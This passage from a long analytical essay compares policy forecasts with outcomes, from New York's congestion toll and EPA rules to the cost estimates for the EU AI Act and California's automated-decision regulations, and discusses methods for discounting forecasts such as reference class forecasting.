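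None of the three highways on the list slowed enough to need action. The update had predicted 8.5% more traffic and a four-minute delay in the morning on the expressway leading to the Queens–Midtown Tunnel, but traffic there fell by 3% and moved slightly faster. It had also predicted 413 more vehicles in the evening peak hour on the FDR Drive, the toll-free highway along the East River. Northbound traffic there rose by 266 to 396 vehicles and southbound traffic by 213 to 249, so drivers did divert to it, as predicted. The predictions were for a $15 toll, so smaller effects at $9 are unsurprising, but the lower toll does not explain why traffic on the expressway fell.

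Before the toll began, the MTA acted on the FDR Drive forecast by deciding to charge drivers who go north on the highway, leave at Houston Street and turn back south. Based on the model, drivers seemed likely to use this route to avoid the toll. If the measure worked, it made the original forecast look too high, so a result below the forecast would not by itself show that the model was wrong.

The MTA concluded that the toll had caused fewer adverse effects than predicted. But its street-level checks mainly covered places where the model had predicted problems. Such checks can show that a predicted problem didn't occur, but they can't find problems the model missed, for example at the other 98 intersections.

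### Two findings on air quality

The federal assessment predicted no significant change in air quality. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) tested this prediction with a full year of data. It used measurements from the Van Wyck site, weather and long-term trends to estimate what pollution elsewhere would have been without the toll. It found no significant effect in the zone on fine particles, black carbon or two nitrogen gases.

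The analysis found one exception near the monitored highways, on the Brooklyn–Queens Expressway, where one pollutant improved less than expected. Across 24 comparisons (six sites and four pollutants), chance alone would usually produce about one such result. Truck traffic on that road had also fallen.

A Cornell University study reached a very different conclusion. Fine particles fell by 22% in the zone and also fell across the city and suburbs, according to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary. The 22% figure appears to describe daily peaks, which can change more than averages do.

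The health department's result fits the sources of the pollution better than a 22% fall does. Vehicles produce about 14% of the city's fine particle emissions, and heating, cooking and construction produce much of the rest. If that share applied in the zone, cutting traffic by 10% would reduce fine particles by roughly 1.4%, and removing every vehicle would reduce them by about 14%. The department measured 8.2 micrograms per cubic metre in the zone in spring 2024 and 7.8 in spring 2025, a 5% fall that was not statistically significant. Drifting pollution could raise traffic's share on some streets, but a 22% fall across a whole neighbourhood would need another cause. Regional changes, such as in wildfire smoke, are the most likely cause, and a control site helps to separate them from the effect of the toll.

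The MTA also reports a 6.1% fall in greenhouse gases from vehicles in the zone. StreetLight calculated this figure from its own estimates of miles driven, so it is not independent evidence.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2031

The agencies have published forecasts for the next two increases, so researchers can test them when the new tolls start.

| Peak toll for a car | Vehicles entering | Miles driven | Net revenue a year |
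|---|---|---|---|
| $9 (2025–2027) | −13.4% | −6.4% | $0.5 billion |
| $12 (2028–2030) | −15.5% | −7.6% | $0.7 billion |
| $15 (from 2031) | −17.3% | −8.9% | $0.9 billion |

All the cuts in traffic are relative to having no toll. In the model, a $9 toll removes 13.4% of vehicles, and raising it to $12 removes another 2.1 percentage points. Drivers in Sweden also responded less to increases in the charge than to its introduction. Correcting the 2028 forecast for the first-year error would lower the predicted cut from 15.5% to about 13%, but a similar correction based on Stockholm would have made the Gothenburg forecast less accurate.

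The change in 2028 should be easier to measure than the one in 2025, because the toll system will have counted vehicles continuously for three years. But it will be much smaller. Moving from a 13.4% cut to a 15.5% cut means 2.4% fewer vehicles than under the $9 toll, or about 14,000 a day. Evaluators will have to separate that reduction from ordinary changes in traffic, without an untolled Manhattan for comparison.

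The revenue forecast looks low. In its first ten months the toll brought in $57.3 million a month and cost $10.5 million a month to run. If every charge rises by a third and 2.4% fewer vehicles pay, net revenue would be about $770 million a year, above the forecast $700 million. Komanoff's model gives a similar result, with each $3 increase adding $20 million a month. He also expects the 2028 increase to raise the speed gain in the zone from 4.3% to 5.8%. Analysts could not detect a difference that small without first agreeing on how to measure speed.

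The increases may not happen on schedule. The federal government tried to end the programme in 2025, and a court injunction that May kept the toll in place while the case continued. The Citizens Budget Commission warned in 2026 that politics could also interfere with the planned increases.

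## Why forecasts miss and how to discount them

New York's toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028, and anyone planning for it has to decide how far to trust a forecast that nobody can check yet. Models fail for a few general reasons. Large samples of old forecasts show how big the errors usually are, which helps a reader decide how much to discount a new one.

### Behaviour that changes with the rule

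Analysts use data gathered under the old rules to estimate how people will respond to new ones. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that people's past behaviour depended partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the responses that analysts had treated as fixed. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, the firm pays 14% interest, and used machines sell for the price of new ones less wear. Owning the machine for a year costs $114 in price and interest minus its $85 resale value, or $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the purchase price to $90 but also cuts the resale value to $76.50, so the yearly cost falls only to $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

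Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and, in any year without it, has a one-in-five chance of returning the next. In a year with the credit, the firm pays $90 for a machine it expects to sell for $85, and the yearly cost is $17.60. In a year without it, the yearly cost is $30.70, because the credit might return and lower the resale value. The temporary credit therefore saves $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one, which gives firms a much stronger reason to buy while it lasts. The standard forecasts of the time implicitly treated every credit as permanent. If the credit were available every other year, its true effect would be about seven times the standard forecast.

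Lucas concluded that a model's record in ordinary short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. The best reply is that economists have to measure how large the problem is. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy of forward-looking people and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as US policy had actually changed. A simple model that ignored expectations stayed remarkably stable when fitted to the simulated data. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered in practice. Other economists answer that the usual statistical tests can easily miss the instability Lucas warned about.

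There are also ways around the problem. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique limits its own method, but repeats an older argument that people are slow to notice a small enough change. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that for a broad family of models, evidence on how people reacted to past surprises and announcements is enough to forecast the effects of a different rule.

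These replies are more useful to a central bank than to a transport department. Interest rates have changed hundreds of times, but New York had never charged drivers for using Manhattan's streets before this toll. The toll is also scheduled to reach $15 in 2031, so a household may change jobs or sell its car while the toll is still $9. If so, the traffic reduction measured in 2025 overstates the effect of a permanent $9 toll.

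Lucas advised forecasting only the effects of rules that the public knows and understands, because then analysts and citizens expect the same thing. Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to predict people's responses must take those people "into their confidence". New York's toll schedule follows that advice, although drivers may doubt the schedule because of the lawsuits over the toll.

### Responses that the model leaves out

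A model can also fail because firms respond in a way the modeller did not include. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently than the agency had expected.

The EPA expected most plants to meet a rule on fumes from car paint by installing expensive equipment to clean the air. Manufacturers changed the paint instead, and some negotiated with suppliers for all their plants at once. The agency also expected a rule on railway engines to lead operators to rebuild most long-distance locomotives to the new standard within ten years, but they rebuilt about 6%. Harrington and colleagues describe a more extreme case from the 1970s, when officials estimated that a limit on a chemical residue would force farmers to destroy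 at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers found ways to adapt and destroyed three.

When a model leaves out ways firms could respond to a rule, it tends to overestimate their costs, because a firm will normally choose an omitted response only if it is cheaper than the modeled ones. It can also overestimate the benefits. New York's delivery apps, for example, moved the tipping screen, and couriers lost much of the income the city had counted on.

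Adding more responses to a model may improve its forecasts, but each one needs its own assumptions. When the EPA forecast the effects of a renewable fuel mandate, it assumed large supplies of ethanol made from grass and farm waste. Producers never reached that scale, and the mandate probably cost more than forecast. Fraas and colleagues recommend testing the most uncertain assumptions separately. They also want agencies to model how firms make decisions instead of just pricing a particular piece of equipment, as agencies have often done.

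### Forecasters with a stake

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, argues that many forecasts miss because they are biased. In 2005 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecasts with results for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts overstated passenger numbers by 106% on average, and nine out of ten were too high. Flyvbjerg reasons that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters learn, but these errors were one-sided and had not shrunk in 30 years. The remaining explanations are optimism, which the forecaster may not notice, and deliberate misrepresentation to get a project approved.

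Some historical examples support the second explanation. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road network, is said to have routinely understated costs to win approval, then asked for more money once construction began. Harrington and colleagues also cite a study of eight US cities where officials grossly overestimated rail ridership at a time when federal subsidies favoured expensive rail lines over buses.

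In 2013 Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau replied that one-sided errors don't prove deception, because honest forecasts can produce them too. If a government builds the projects with the best forecasts, it will tend to build those whose forecasts happened to be too optimistic.

Regulators' cost forecasts are a second problem for Flyvbjerg's argument. An agency that wants a rule has a motive to understate its cost, but Harrington and colleagues found that agencies overstated total costs much more often than they understated them. The difference may lie in who objects. On a building project, the agency and the contractor both want the work to go ahead, so neither gains from pointing out a low estimate. A regulated industry will protest if the estimate is too low, and it also supplies most of the data. Few people have as strong a reason to complain about an estimate that is too high. Agencies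 also often have to show that firms can comply using existing technology, which produces an upper limit rather than a best guess.

A reader therefore needs to know both the forecaster's motive and whether anyone with access to the data had a reason to challenge the figure. Both errors in the broadcasters' forecast for the incentive auction made a large auction look easy, which suited the clients. But other analysts' revenue forecasts were nearly as far off, so the clients' interest only partly explains why the forecast missed.

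### Precise figures from weak assumptions

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for another failing, in which officials publish an exact figure that depends on assumptions few people would accept if they saw them written down. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate had no range, although it depended on how millions of people and thousands of employers would react.

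Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. An analyst should start with the weakest useful assumptions, report the full range of results consistent with them, and then show how much each further assumption narrows that range. In the earlier merger example, two demand curves fitted the same sales data equally well, but one implied a price rise of 13% and the other a rise of 80%. If a report gives only the 13% figure, readers can't see that it depends on the choice of demand curve.

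Officials can fairly object that they have to make a decision, and a range like "between 13% and 80%" leaves them to pick a number themselves. A published range can also be wrong, as it was for Nasdaq's switch to decimal prices. But a wide range may be enough to decide, as in the merger example, where the cost saving needed to keep prices from rising is the same under both curves.

### Selection and the optimiser's curse

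Nobody can test the forecast for a rule that a government rejected, and researchers don't test a random sample of the rest. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' 1999 draft used market incentives such as tradable permits, though such rules make up a tiny fraction of US regulation. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight, which pushes the sample towards overestimates. The researchers suggest that economists feel a personal stake in how such rules turn out. Studies of power plants dominate the later literature because the plants file detailed reports. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for retrospective evidence on the economic merit of federal rules and found only five rules that qualified, all from the road safety agency.

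Choosing between forecasts also creates an error of its own, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe. Suppose a government has three options, each truly worth 10. Analysts forecast the value of each without bias, but with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The forecasts might come out at 7, 11 and 16, and the government picks the 16. The highest of three such draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, so the chosen option will on average have a forecast of

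10 + 0.85 × 5 ≈ 14.2

Suppose a government must choose among three options that would each deliver a benefit of 10, and it picks the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5, the winning forecast will average 14.2. The government should therefore expect the chosen option to fall short of its forecast by 4.2, even though the analysts did nothing wrong. With ten such options, the winning forecast would average 17.7.

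The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are worth 5, 10 and 15, the government picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 2.7. If they are worth 0, 10 and 20, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the average disappointment is only about 1. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of their original simulation, in which an error understated the disappointment by more than half in both cases.

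Choosing the highest forecast causes less disappointment when the forecasts share their errors. Analysts usually run all the options through one model, and if its elasticity is too high, every option looks too good and the ranking may not change. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all three options, the disappointment caused by choosing falls from 4.2 to 2.1. The shared error remains, but picking the highest forecast does not add to it. The curse is therefore worst when rival forecasters compete, for example when a government awards a toll road to whichever company expects the most traffic and so bids the most.

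### How far past forecasts missed

That may be one reason toll road forecasts have such a poor record. In 2009 Robert Bain, a traffic consultant, reported on more than 100 privately financed toll roads, which on average carried 23% less traffic than forecast. Forecasts for ordinary roads have been better. Traffic on the 183 road projects in Flyvbjerg's sample was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, though half of the forecasts were off by more than 20%.

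The largest study, by Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues in 2022, covers 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the average miss, regardless of direction, was 17%. Roads that opened before the early 2000s tended to carry more traffic than forecast, and later ones carried less. Much of that change reflects the recession after 2008. Adjusted for unemployment, traffic was 1% above forecast on average.

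The evidence on forecasts of regulatory cost has also shifted. A 1980 consultancy review found that the EPA's forecasts of industries' capital spending ranged from 26% below to 156% above the reported figures. The 1999 draft by Harrington and colleagues gives 6 as the number of rules with underestimated total costs, but its results table lists 2 such rules and 6 more that the researchers could not judge. Their 2000 paper expanded the sample to 28 rules and found that total cost was overestimated for 14 and underestimated for 3.

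In one of the newest reviews, Fraas and colleagues found no general tendency for forecasts to overestimate or underestimate costs. They add that the earlier reviews were small, often covered the same rules and sometimes used rough proxies for actual cost.

| What analysts forecast | Cases | How the forecasts compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rail passengers (2005) | 27 | Far too high, by 106% on average |
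| Traffic on private toll roads (2009) | Over 100 | Too high; traffic was 23% below forecast |
| Traffic on roads (2005) | 183 | Too low; traffic was 9.5% above forecast |
| Traffic on roads (2022) | 1,291 | Slightly too high; traffic was 6% below forecast |
| Total cost of regulations (2000) | 28 | Too high for 14, too low for 3 |
| Cost per unit, EPA rules (2021) | 13 | Too high for 4, too low for at least 2, otherwise unclear |

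The traffic samples test forecasts of total traffic, while a forecast for a new rule estimates the difference between the totals with and without the rule. A 17% error in total traffic is larger than the effect of New York's toll. Subtracting one model run from another cancels much of that error, since both runs contain it, but the result then depends entirely on how the model represents drivers' reactions to the toll.

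There are six comparisons of forecast and actual traffic for congestion charges. Traffic fell by more than forecast in Singapore and Bergen, which are both in Harrington and colleagues' sample, and in London and Stockholm. It fell by less in Gothenburg and New York. Six cases, split four to two, are too few to justify correcting forecasts in either direction. Economic models have no common bias either. The 1992 models of NAFTA predicted far too little trade growth, while the simulations of 101 consumer goods mergers typically predicted price changes that were too large.

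### Weighing a forecast against similar cases

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to start from the results of similar past cases. Flyvbjerg developed the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, and Britain's Department for Transport adopted it for project budgets in 2004. Planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project to have an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

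That method corrects a forecast by the size of past errors. An analyst can also weigh the forecast against the average effect of similar rules, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

combined = (F / s² + C / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²)

F is the model's forecast and s is the standard deviation of its error. C is the average effect in the reference class and t is the standard deviation of the effects within it. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% cut in traffic with a standard deviation of 10, while similar rules cut traffic by 10% on average with a standard deviation of 5. The weights are 1/100 and 1/25, so the forecast counts for a fifth and the class for four-fifths:

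0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5, slightly smaller than that of the class alone. If the model's forecasts usually missed by 5 instead of 10, the estimate would be 15, and if they missed by 2.5, it would be 18. The analyst should therefore base s on the errors of earlier forecasts rather than on the spread of the model's own runs, which is usually too narrow.

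Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the optimiser's curse by pulling forecasts towards the average, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment is largest for the most uncertain forecasts, which are the most likely to rank highest by luck.

New York's toll gives a rough test of the method. Tolls cut traffic by about 15% in London, 20% in Stockholm and 12% in Gothenburg, an average of 15.7% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The forecasts for those cities missed by about 3.2 points, taking the middle of London's forecast range. Combining New York's official forecast of 13.4% with the three-city average, using those two figures to set the weights, gives 14.3%. Traffic in New York actually fell by 11%, so the adjustment would have made the forecast less accurate. The reference class was small, with only three cities that counted traffic in different ways, and New York's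 model was already fairly accurate.

The method would have helped more with the incentive auction, because the earlier US auctions were a better guide to its prices than the latest one.

### Who chooses the class, and what if none fits

The same auction illustrates the main objection. Analysts who relied on the latest sale could say that they too were using a similar past case, and the most recent one. A forecaster with a stake in the result can choose a convenient set of past cases as easily as a convenient elasticity. New York's toll could be compared with European congestion charges, American toll roads or the city's own tolled tunnels, and each group would give a different average.

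An agency can reduce this problem by naming the reference class before it runs the model, or by having someone outside the agency choose it. It can also publish the result for every class a reasonable critic might propose, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

Another objection is that a new kind of rule may have no similar cases. The analyst can then use a broader class and admit that its effects vary more. In the example above, raising the class's standard deviation from 5 to 20 moves the combined estimate from 12 to 18, close to the model's own forecast. A poor class therefore does little damage as long as its standard deviation reflects how poor it is. But for a rule without precedent, the model's typical error is also unknown, so the formula turns two guesses into a precise answer, which is the habit Manski criticises.

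Averaging a forecast with results from London and Stockholm adds little if the modellers took their elasticity from those cities, because it counts the same evidence twice. An average error also doesn't identify its cause, so correcting one suspect input, as Gothenburg's modellers did, can work better than scaling the whole forecast.

### Pilots, stages and published ranges

When neither the model nor the reference class is reliable, a government can collect new evidence before committing to a rule. Suppose a pilot of the rule in the example finds a cut of 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Combining that result with the earlier estimate of 12% gives 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so one moderately precise pilot moves the estimate most of the way to the pilot's result.

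The 2016 tick size pilot had a randomly chosen control group, which no forecast can offer. But a pilot misses effects that appear only when a rule covers everyone. A pilot pay floor for a tenth of drivers, for example, could not show what happens to fares when every company's costs rise at once. The Lucas critique also applies, because firms may respond differently to a pilot they expect to end, as they do to a temporary tax credit. Stockholm's congestion charge trial avoided the first problem by covering the whole city centre, and evaluators got a second test when the charge was switched off.

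Introducing a rule in stages delays less of the benefit than a pilot does, and each stage produces measurements for the next decision. Fraas and colleagues advise agencies to analyse the phase-in period in advance and to decide, when adopting a rule, what they will measure, how, and with which data. New York's toll shows the need for such planning, because the MTA published its estimate of traffic without the toll for only the first year. However, people may respond less to later stages than to the first, as drivers did in Sweden.

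Regulators can also design rules to adjust when a forecast is wrong. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting firms choose how to comply, which makes a rule less vulnerable to surprises, and points to escape hatches that take effect if costs are much higher than expected. The FCC's adjustable clearing target worked similarly, so a bad revenue forecast delayed the sale but did not make it fail.

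Publishing a range of forecasts is the easiest alternative. It causes no delay but adds no evidence, so it is most useful if agencies attach probabilities and later check them against outcomes. Regulators can hardly try out a merger or introduce it in stages, so a range with a known track record may be the best available guide.

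## Model-based forecasts in AI regulation, 2021 to 2026

The European Union and California both published economic forecasts before adopting rules on AI, and industry groups responded with their own. Most of the duties they modelled have barely begun, if at all, so nobody can yet calculate a forecast ratio for any of them. But the documents include their calculations, so outsiders can redo them.

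### The EU's cost per system

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or sorts job applicants. Before proposing the law in April 2021, the Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate its costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) listed the tasks that five requirements would create, estimated the minutes each would take and multiplied the total by a wage of €32 an hour. This method, the Standard Cost Model, does not account for companies raising prices, redesigning products or leaving the market in response.

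The work came to 343 hours, or €10,977 per system. Purchased data, security testing and a fifth of a staff post raised the cost to €29,277, about 17% of the €170,000 assumed value of an average AI system.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) started from the same figures but counted only some of them.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Counted |
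| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because companies already check that their products work |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, because the system's user pays it |

The three counted items total €10,780. The Commission subtracted about a third for work companies would do anyway, which left €6,000–7,000, or roughly 4% of the system's value. An outside review, where the law requires one, would add €3,000–7,500.

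To estimate the total, the Commission multiplied 4–5% by a forecast of up to €65 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025, which gives about €3 billion. It then assumed that 5–15% of applications would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to €100–500 million. The 5–15% share was a judgment, since legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

### How the same study produced €31 billion

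Three months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, published a far larger figure. Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The €31 billion matches one row of the CEPS study, which applies the full €29,277 to every AI system in the EU and adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025.

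CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study had put at 10% of the total, and that the 17% applies only to a company that does not already do any of the required work. The table shows how much each assumption matters for a single year.

| Assumptions | EU cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, full cost | €11.4 billion |
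| 10% of systems, full cost | €1.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, minus work companies already do | €0.7 billion |
| The same, plus the cost of proving compliance | €1.5 billion |
| Commission's version, including outside reviews | €0.2–0.6 billion |

The first row also uses the higher of two market forecasts. The lower one would give €5.5 billion.

CEPS was right that €31 billion was not its estimate of the law's cost. But Mueller had a point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depends on the share of systems the law would cover. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, disputed the 10% figure for that share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) and asked Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies and found that 18% were high-risk,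 42% were not and 40% were unclear. If the true share lies between 18% and 58%, the Commission's method gives €500 million to €1.7 billion instead of €100–500 million. The 106 systems were not a random sample, but they are better evidence than the assumed 10%.

The two sides also disagreed about costs for small companies. Mueller warned that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, about sixty times the Commission's estimate of €6,000–7,000. His figure combines up to €330,050 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to run it. Both amounts come from the CEPS study, which relied mostly on one Philips expert's description of a medical device maker with 100 employees. In the article that quoted Mueller on the high-risk share, Commission staff said that counting the cost of a quality management system would be "misleading" because most companies making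 AI systems already have one. Mueller's and the Commission's estimates can both be right for different companies, so a single average is of little use to a start-up.

In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson point out, as the think tank had not, that the Commission's impact assessment left out some categories of cost included in the study it relied on, so readers should treat the assessment and the study as separate sources. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments, had also given this one a negative opinion.

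### The EU law changed after the forecast

The Commission's 2021 cost forecast does not cover the duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that legislators added before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. Even on the original timetable, companies would have had only four months' experience of the duties by December 2026, too little to judge the forecast's accuracy. One assumption in the 2021 assessment, that harmonised standards would spare small firms much of the work, had already failed. In its simplification proposal, the Commission warned that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities risked raising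 compliance costs significantly.

The Commission said that the wider digital package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. If the AI Act's high-risk duties cost €100–500 million a year, changing them cannot save more than that. The savings could be much larger if complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year, as the trade body DIGITALEUROPE estimates, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

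Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests caution about forecast savings. In 2012 the Commission forecast that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year by replacing separate national laws. It took effect in 2018, and a survey quoted in the AI Act's assessment found that 40% of small and medium-sized firms spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year. The survey did not measure savings, so it does not refute the forecast.

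### California's economy-wide forecast

California's privacy regulator proposed rules in 2024 that would require companies to run cybersecurity audits, assess privacy risks, and let people opt out of some automated decisions about them. State law requires an economic assessment of any major regulation. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions as follows:

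60 working days × 4 to 6 hours × $91.14 an hour = $21,874 to $32,810 per business

The researchers based the hours on their own reading of the rules and on estimates industry experts had given for other parts of the package. They did not know how many businesses used such technology, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 companies the privacy law covers. The published $835 million is the average of the three scenarios. The lowest combination gives $286 million and the highest gives $1.7 billion.

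Complying with all the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, mostly for the audits. The researchers put that cost into a computable general equilibrium model of the state, the type used for NAFTA. In the model, it lowers investment by $31 billion, the state's economic output by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs. Each dollar of cost therefore reduces output by almost $8. The researchers explain that investment reacts to the change in profit, which is large in the first year.

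The model forecasts employment 126,000 below the baseline in 2030 but 241,000 above it in 2036, because the model includes growing savings from reduced cybercrime. The business lobby's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* (CalChamber) cites the loss of 126,000 jobs but not the later gain.

The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but asked why total investment in the state would end up almost 36% higher. It also noticed that the assessment put a $6 billion gain at 0.3% of state revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $2 trillion. The correct figure is 2–3%.

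### An error that compounds

The estimated savings from reduced cybercrime contained a more serious mistake. Genest and Williams (2024), two consultants hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, reported in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the assessment had calculated annual growth in losses by dividing the total growth from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, and had then compounded the result.

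Losses from corporate data breaches had grown about 6.3-fold in seven years, or about 30% a year, but the assessment used a rate of 66%. At 30% a year, losses would grow about 30-fold from 2023 to 2036, compared with more than 700-fold at 66%.

With the correct rates, the projected losses for 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The assessment then assumed that victims report only 20% of losses and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of them:

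105.2 / 0.2 × 12.6% ≈ $66.3 billion

9.2 / 0.2 × 12.6% ≈ $5.8 billion

Even the smaller benefit would be well above the rules' cost of about $0.5 billion in 2036. On these figures, preventing 1% of losses would cover that year's cost, but it is uncertain whether the rules would prevent even that much. The 12.6% comes from an IBM report on what makes data breaches expensive, which did not test audits. Genest and Williams add that one study in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

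The consultants worked for an opponent of the rules, but their correction of the growth rates is still valid. Their claims about innovation are much weaker. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, convert it into $400 billion a year for California, and argue that losing a small fraction of this would exceed the rules' benefits. They offer no evidence on what fraction the rules would eliminate.

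### What the revision changed

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules. It dropped the definition of artificial intelligence and the duties triggered by profiling people for advertising, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). It also excluded automated decisions with human involvement. The National Law Review reported that these changes would cut the first-year cost by 64%, or about $2.25 billion. The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Most of the fall came from removing duties, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the first estimate.

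The estimated benefits rose in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025. It estimates benefits of $282 billion over ten years, including $111 billion in 2037. The 2037 figure is 67% higher than the earlier estimate for 2036, so the agency appears to have kept the growth rate that the consultants had criticised. The statement also compares the final rules with two alternatives.

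| Option | Cost over ten years | Benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Less stringent alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| More stringent alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

In the table, the "less stringent" option costs more than the adopted rules, and the "more stringent" option has smaller benefits. The most likely explanation is that the agency updated the figures for its own rules but kept those for the alternatives from the first assessment. The table therefore cannot show which option is best, which is the main thing a regulator needs from a forecast.

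The only benefit with a dollar value is reduced cybercrime, which the agency attributes to the audits and risk assessments. The rules on automated decisions therefore have a cost in the forecast but no measured benefit, so any cut to them appears to save money without losing any benefit. The agency said that most of the expected benefits, including protection from discrimination, could not be quantified.

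The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but the duties on automated decisions don't begin until January 2027 (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of existing activities, and the audits phase in until 2030, so nobody can check the cost forecast before 2030. The baseline can be checked sooner, because it predicts cybercrime before the rules have had any effect and the FBI publishes new figures on reported losses every year.

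### Colorado and federal pre-emption

In forecasting the cost of California's rules, Behnke and colleagues reasoned that companies already complying with Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems would have less left to do in California. They expected ongoing costs to fall from 30% to 15% of the first-year cost as more places adopted similar laws. But Colorado's law had not taken effect when California finalised its rules in September 2025, because legislators had postponed it to June 2026.

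The case for federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, rests on the opposite assumption, that each new state law adds to the cost. ITIF applied this reasoning to privacy in 2022, estimating that 50 separate state laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years just for complying with laws outside their home state. That total is far too high if companies can reuse most of their work from one state in the next, but it may not be if the states' definitions conflict. Researchers could measure the added work by asking companies that operate in several states how many extra hours each new law took, but neither forecast relies on such data.

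### Growth models of AI automation

Other models simulate the whole course of AI development instead of the effects of individual laws. In GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI. AI can then perform a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. People in the model foresee these returns and invest accordingly. Advocates on either side can use a model like this, citing large forecast gains to argue against delay or rapid automation to argue that preparation is urgent.

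The size of the gain depends greatly on how well plentiful output from automated tasks can make up for scarce output from the others. Suppose AI performs a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. In a simplified version of such a model, total output is multiplied by

(1 − f)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

where σ, a number below 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If AI takes over 30% of tasks, output rises 1.4-fold when σ is close to 0, 2-fold when it is 0.5 and 5.9-fold when it is 0.8. As in the NAFTA models, the analyst has to choose this number, and past data do not reveal much about it, because no economy has ever automated so many tasks so quickly.

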